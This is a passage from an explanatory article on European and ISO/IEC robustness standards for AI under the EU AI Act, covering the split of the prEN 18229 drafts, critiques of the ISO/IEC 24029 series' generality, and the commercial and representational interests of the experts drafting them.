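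Agents, which take many actions in a row, are even harder to assess. The relevant property is reachability, for example whether an agent can ever reach a state where it has deleted a customer's files. ISO/IEC warns that sampling can miss the sequences of actions that lead to such a state, and recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the output space has few enough dimensions. An agent that can write any text or computer command is unlikely to meet that condition.

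SC 42 is addressing some of these problems in other projects. For performance metrics on language tasks, the draft refers assessors to ISO/IEC 23282, which was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). ISO also lists an early project on assessing the quality of generative AI systems that produce text from text prompts. For now, an assessor can use the draft to measure how often a chatbot fails a given test, but has to decide what counts as a failure.

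## The European robustness standard and Ioualalen's case for certification

The ISO/IEC documents have no legal force of their own. In Europe, a separate standard is supposed to connect robustness testing to the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. It also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but sets no thresholds and prescribes no tests. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they say earlier research had largely neglected.

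The EU normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the text. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then gains a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must treat the product as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show that it doesn't. An annex to the standard lists which clauses cover which requirements.

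Suppose a company sells software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. With a cited standard, it could run the standard's tests and show the results. Without one, it would also have to convince an assessor that its own tests were good enough. Even with a cited standard, it may choose its own tests, because harmonised standards are voluntary.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and its recitals cite the unfinished standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027. AI that acts as a safety component in a regulated product,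 such as a medical device, has until 2 August 2028. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own regulation.

### How robustness became Part 5

In March 2024, robustness was one topic in a single project, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. By May 2025, JTC 21 had split the project, and DIN listed accuracy and robustness together as the second part, the draft European standard prEN 18229-2.

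The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had dealt with the last requests for changes to that draft and would soon send its final version to the Commission. The next step would have been the public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote.

JTC 21 divided the framework again. In March, the Serbian standards body, ISS, listed a new third part on transparency and human oversight in its entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. By July, JTC 21 had split those two subjects into separate parts, according to Portail Qualité. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as the fourth part. The fifth part covers robustness, and DIN gives its start date as 4 August 2026.

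| Draft | Subject in February 2026 | Subject after the split |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| prEN 18229-3 | – | Human oversight |
| prEN 18229-4 | – | Accuracy |
| prEN 18229-5 | – | Robustness |

The project entries give no reason for the split, but it may reflect the Commission's request, which lists logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as five separate areas. Each now has its own part. The Commission had also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Separate parts also let the finished ones go ahead. The enquiry on logging ran until 20 August 2026 and the one on human oversight until 7 October,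 whereas DIN's August entry for robustness listed no draft.

The renumbering can mislead manufacturers. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, is non-binding help until the standards are available. It refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, but that number is now assigned to the transparency standard. DIN's entry for it has the old title above the new summary.

Part 5 must still go through an enquiry, publication and the Commission's review before it can have any legal effect. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the AI standards, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if its enquiry succeeded.

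An enquiry can also fall short of the required approval, as the one on the quality management standard, the first of the series, did in January 2026, when it drew 1,288 comments. The standard later passed a formal vote and was on Portail Qualité's list of published standards in July. If Part 5 also takes about six months from the end of its enquiry to publication, the enquiry has to end by around spring 2027 to give the Commission time to review the standard before December.

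### What Europe is likely to take from ISO/IEC 24029

Ilyes Azouani, a contributor to Part 5 who directs an AI testing laboratory at CLR Labs in France, has given the clearest public description of it. StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standards experts, published the description in his profile, *Ilyes AZOUANI*. He writes that the ISO/IEC 24029 series will supply the methods. A provider would describe the intended domain, test rare and extreme conditions, and set thresholds for stability and sensitivity.

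The European standard's main addition concerns thresholds, which Azouani expects to follow from the criteria for acceptable risk. The draft third part of the ISO/IEC series lets an organisation set and justify its own. Under the European approach, the X-ray company would first have to decide how many missed cases of tuberculosis are tolerable, and then work out how far detection may fall on images from an old scanner. It would still make the decision itself, but an assessor could check whether the threshold followed from the stated risk.

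Azouani also describes a clear division between robustness, which concerns whether the system works correctly, and cybersecurity, which has its own draft, prEN 18282. According to StandICT.eu, the cybersecurity draft covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The robustness standard would therefore cover mud on a road sign, while the cybersecurity standard would cover a sticker designed to fool the car. Azouani argues that this division avoids duplicate or contradictory evaluations. Some evidence will still serve both purposes, because a proof that no change below a certain size alters the model's answer holds whether the change comes from dirt or an attacker.

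Following ISO/IEC 24029 today gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission doesn't accept international standards automatically. It found ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard. Part 5 avoids this problem if it uses the methods of the 24029 series and adds the requirements needed for the Act.

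### Ioualalen's role and his public arguments

Ioualalen edits the 24029 series and, according to Numalis, also contributes actively to JTC 21's trustworthiness framework, particularly its robustness requirements. The company expects those requirements to "heavily rely" on the series. The biography published by SIDO also calls him a contributor to the European standards, but neither source calls him the editor of the European text. Experts join JTC 21 through their national bodies, which in France means AFNOR, but neither source mentions a particular post there. Numalis' page wrongly dates the first two ISO/IEC documents to 2019 and 2021 instead of 2021 and 2023.

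Ioualalen's case for certification starts with trust. In an interview, he and his hosts discussed regulation as a framework for both innovation and consumer safety, according to Numalis' *Arnault Ioualalen as a guest in Yuri & Betty*. On its standards page, the company argues that buyers hesitate because AI doesn't fit the established life cycle of software, and that regulation can reassure them by setting objectives. But Numalis thinks "only the industry can establish" the technical requirements, so standards have to turn each objective into something a manufacturer can demonstrate. For robustness, it adds, manufacturers need technical tools as well as good management.

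This argument is convincing for measurement. A parliament lacks the expertise to decide whether a speech recogniser needs a test of its average performance or of its response to each kind of noise, and it would be slow to revise its decision. But setting a threshold, such as how many tuberculosis patients software may miss, isn't a purely technical matter. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on European AI regulation, Gornet (2025) finds that many such value judgements end up in the standards, even where the terms look technical. Patients and doctors have as much reason as engineers to take part in making these judgements.

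Numalis quotes Ioualalen as saying, at a conference in the AI & Society series, that the certifications some sectors impose "still pose objectives that are still difficult to achieve with current techniques". He was explaining why those sectors want new ways to validate neural networks. The competition results for formal verifiers support his claim, at least for vision networks. This difficulty is a reason to develop better proof tools, which his company sells, but also a reason not to require formal proof for every certificate yet.

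His views on language models are harder to establish. A podcast episode on the AI Act and ISO standards also discussed these models, but Numalis' *Exchange with Arnault Ioualalen* lists only the episode's topics, not his opinions.

### Is the series too general?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that the 24029 series leaves providers with too much to interpret. They think "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and under which changes.

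The first choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A filter that selects videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop might prefer a theft detector that catches most thieves, even if it raises more false alarms. The relevant changes depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

Tamponi and colleagues show how much this matters with two published studies of similar neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer on tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays as well. Both teams measured how well their network separated positive from negative cases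 before and after the images changed. But the attacks on the first network wouldn't show how well it performs on patients from another country, and testing the second on American X-rays wouldn't show whether an attacker could fool it.

The Commission requested at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the 24029 series can provide this for every context, and they object that it covers only neural networks. They propose a layered approach instead, in which general standards would define shared terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the likely perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also run a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and their own experiences. The repository would include advice on regulatory sandboxes,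 where companies test systems in nearly real conditions under an authority's supervision.

Their paper came out a month before the December 2025 draft of the third part. The draft addresses some of this with its range of measures and its guidance on data, but it still has no list of perturbations for medical imaging or any other field.

The restriction to neural networks matters less for testing than for proof. The draft's typo tests, for example, would work on a decision tree too. The earlier European draft also covered AI systems in general. Tamponi and colleagues are wrong to call the first part of the series a harmonised standard. It is a technical report, and the Commission said in February 2026 that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

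Bisconti and Galisai (2026) defend general standards in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, though they don't address *Lost in Vagueness* directly. They argue that a general standard can't set meaningful thresholds for every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Instead, they argue, it should define families of tests and let sector standards add their own limits. A clinical standard could then require a minimum detection rate, and a railway standard could use the same tests with different limits. Bisconti has direct experience of the process, since StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists him as a chair among the experts involved in the transparency part.

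Both papers therefore call for general standards with more specific ones below them, but the specific ones are mostly missing. Portail Qualité's July list of JTC 21's major projects includes standards for computer vision, but none on robustness in medicine or transport. A repository could fill the gap sooner than new standards, but its contents would be advice without a presumption of conformity. Someone would also have to stop providers from proposing only the tests that their own products pass.

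### An editor with a product to sell

Numalis has a commercial interest in these standards because its market grows with customers' need for evidence of robustness. On its standardisation page, the company says that complying with ISO/IEC standards "will bring you closer to the AI Act conformity" and then recommends Saimple. It says it also sells help with AI governance and staff skills. Numalis reports that it was raising €5 million when Ioualalen appeared on French business television in November 2023 to talk about testing and certifying AI.

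The published standards show little sign of favouring Saimple. The text needs the committee's consensus and the national bodies' votes, whoever edits it. The second part accepts other formal methods besides Saimple's, so competitors can use it just as well, and the third covers the statistical methods that Numalis plays down in its own slides. The company more plausibly benefits from the demand that standards create, which also helps rival toolmakers; from knowing early what the standards will require, as any committee member does; and from the prestige of having the editor as its chief executive.

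Consensus protects a text only if enough people with different interests can take part. Gornet finds that large multinationals are over-represented in the European standards bodies and have significant influence there. In her interviews with JTC 21 experts, those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money. Her criticism concerns large companies, not small firms like Numalis, but the same lack of time and money makes it harder for outsiders to challenge any well-prepared expert.

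The Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ETUC says 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that the sample may not be representative. Counting experts also doesn't show how much influence each group has, since a company that pays three experts to draft text full-time can have more influence than ten academics who read it in the evenings. "Independents" may include consultants, whose clients are unknown. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, wants consultants to disclose their clients.

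Outsiders can't easily check who is right. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important questions about transparency remained open. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked Commission officials to discuss whether they could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. Numalis advertises Ioualalen's interest, but the public has no comparable way to find out who employs many of the other experts working on Part 5.
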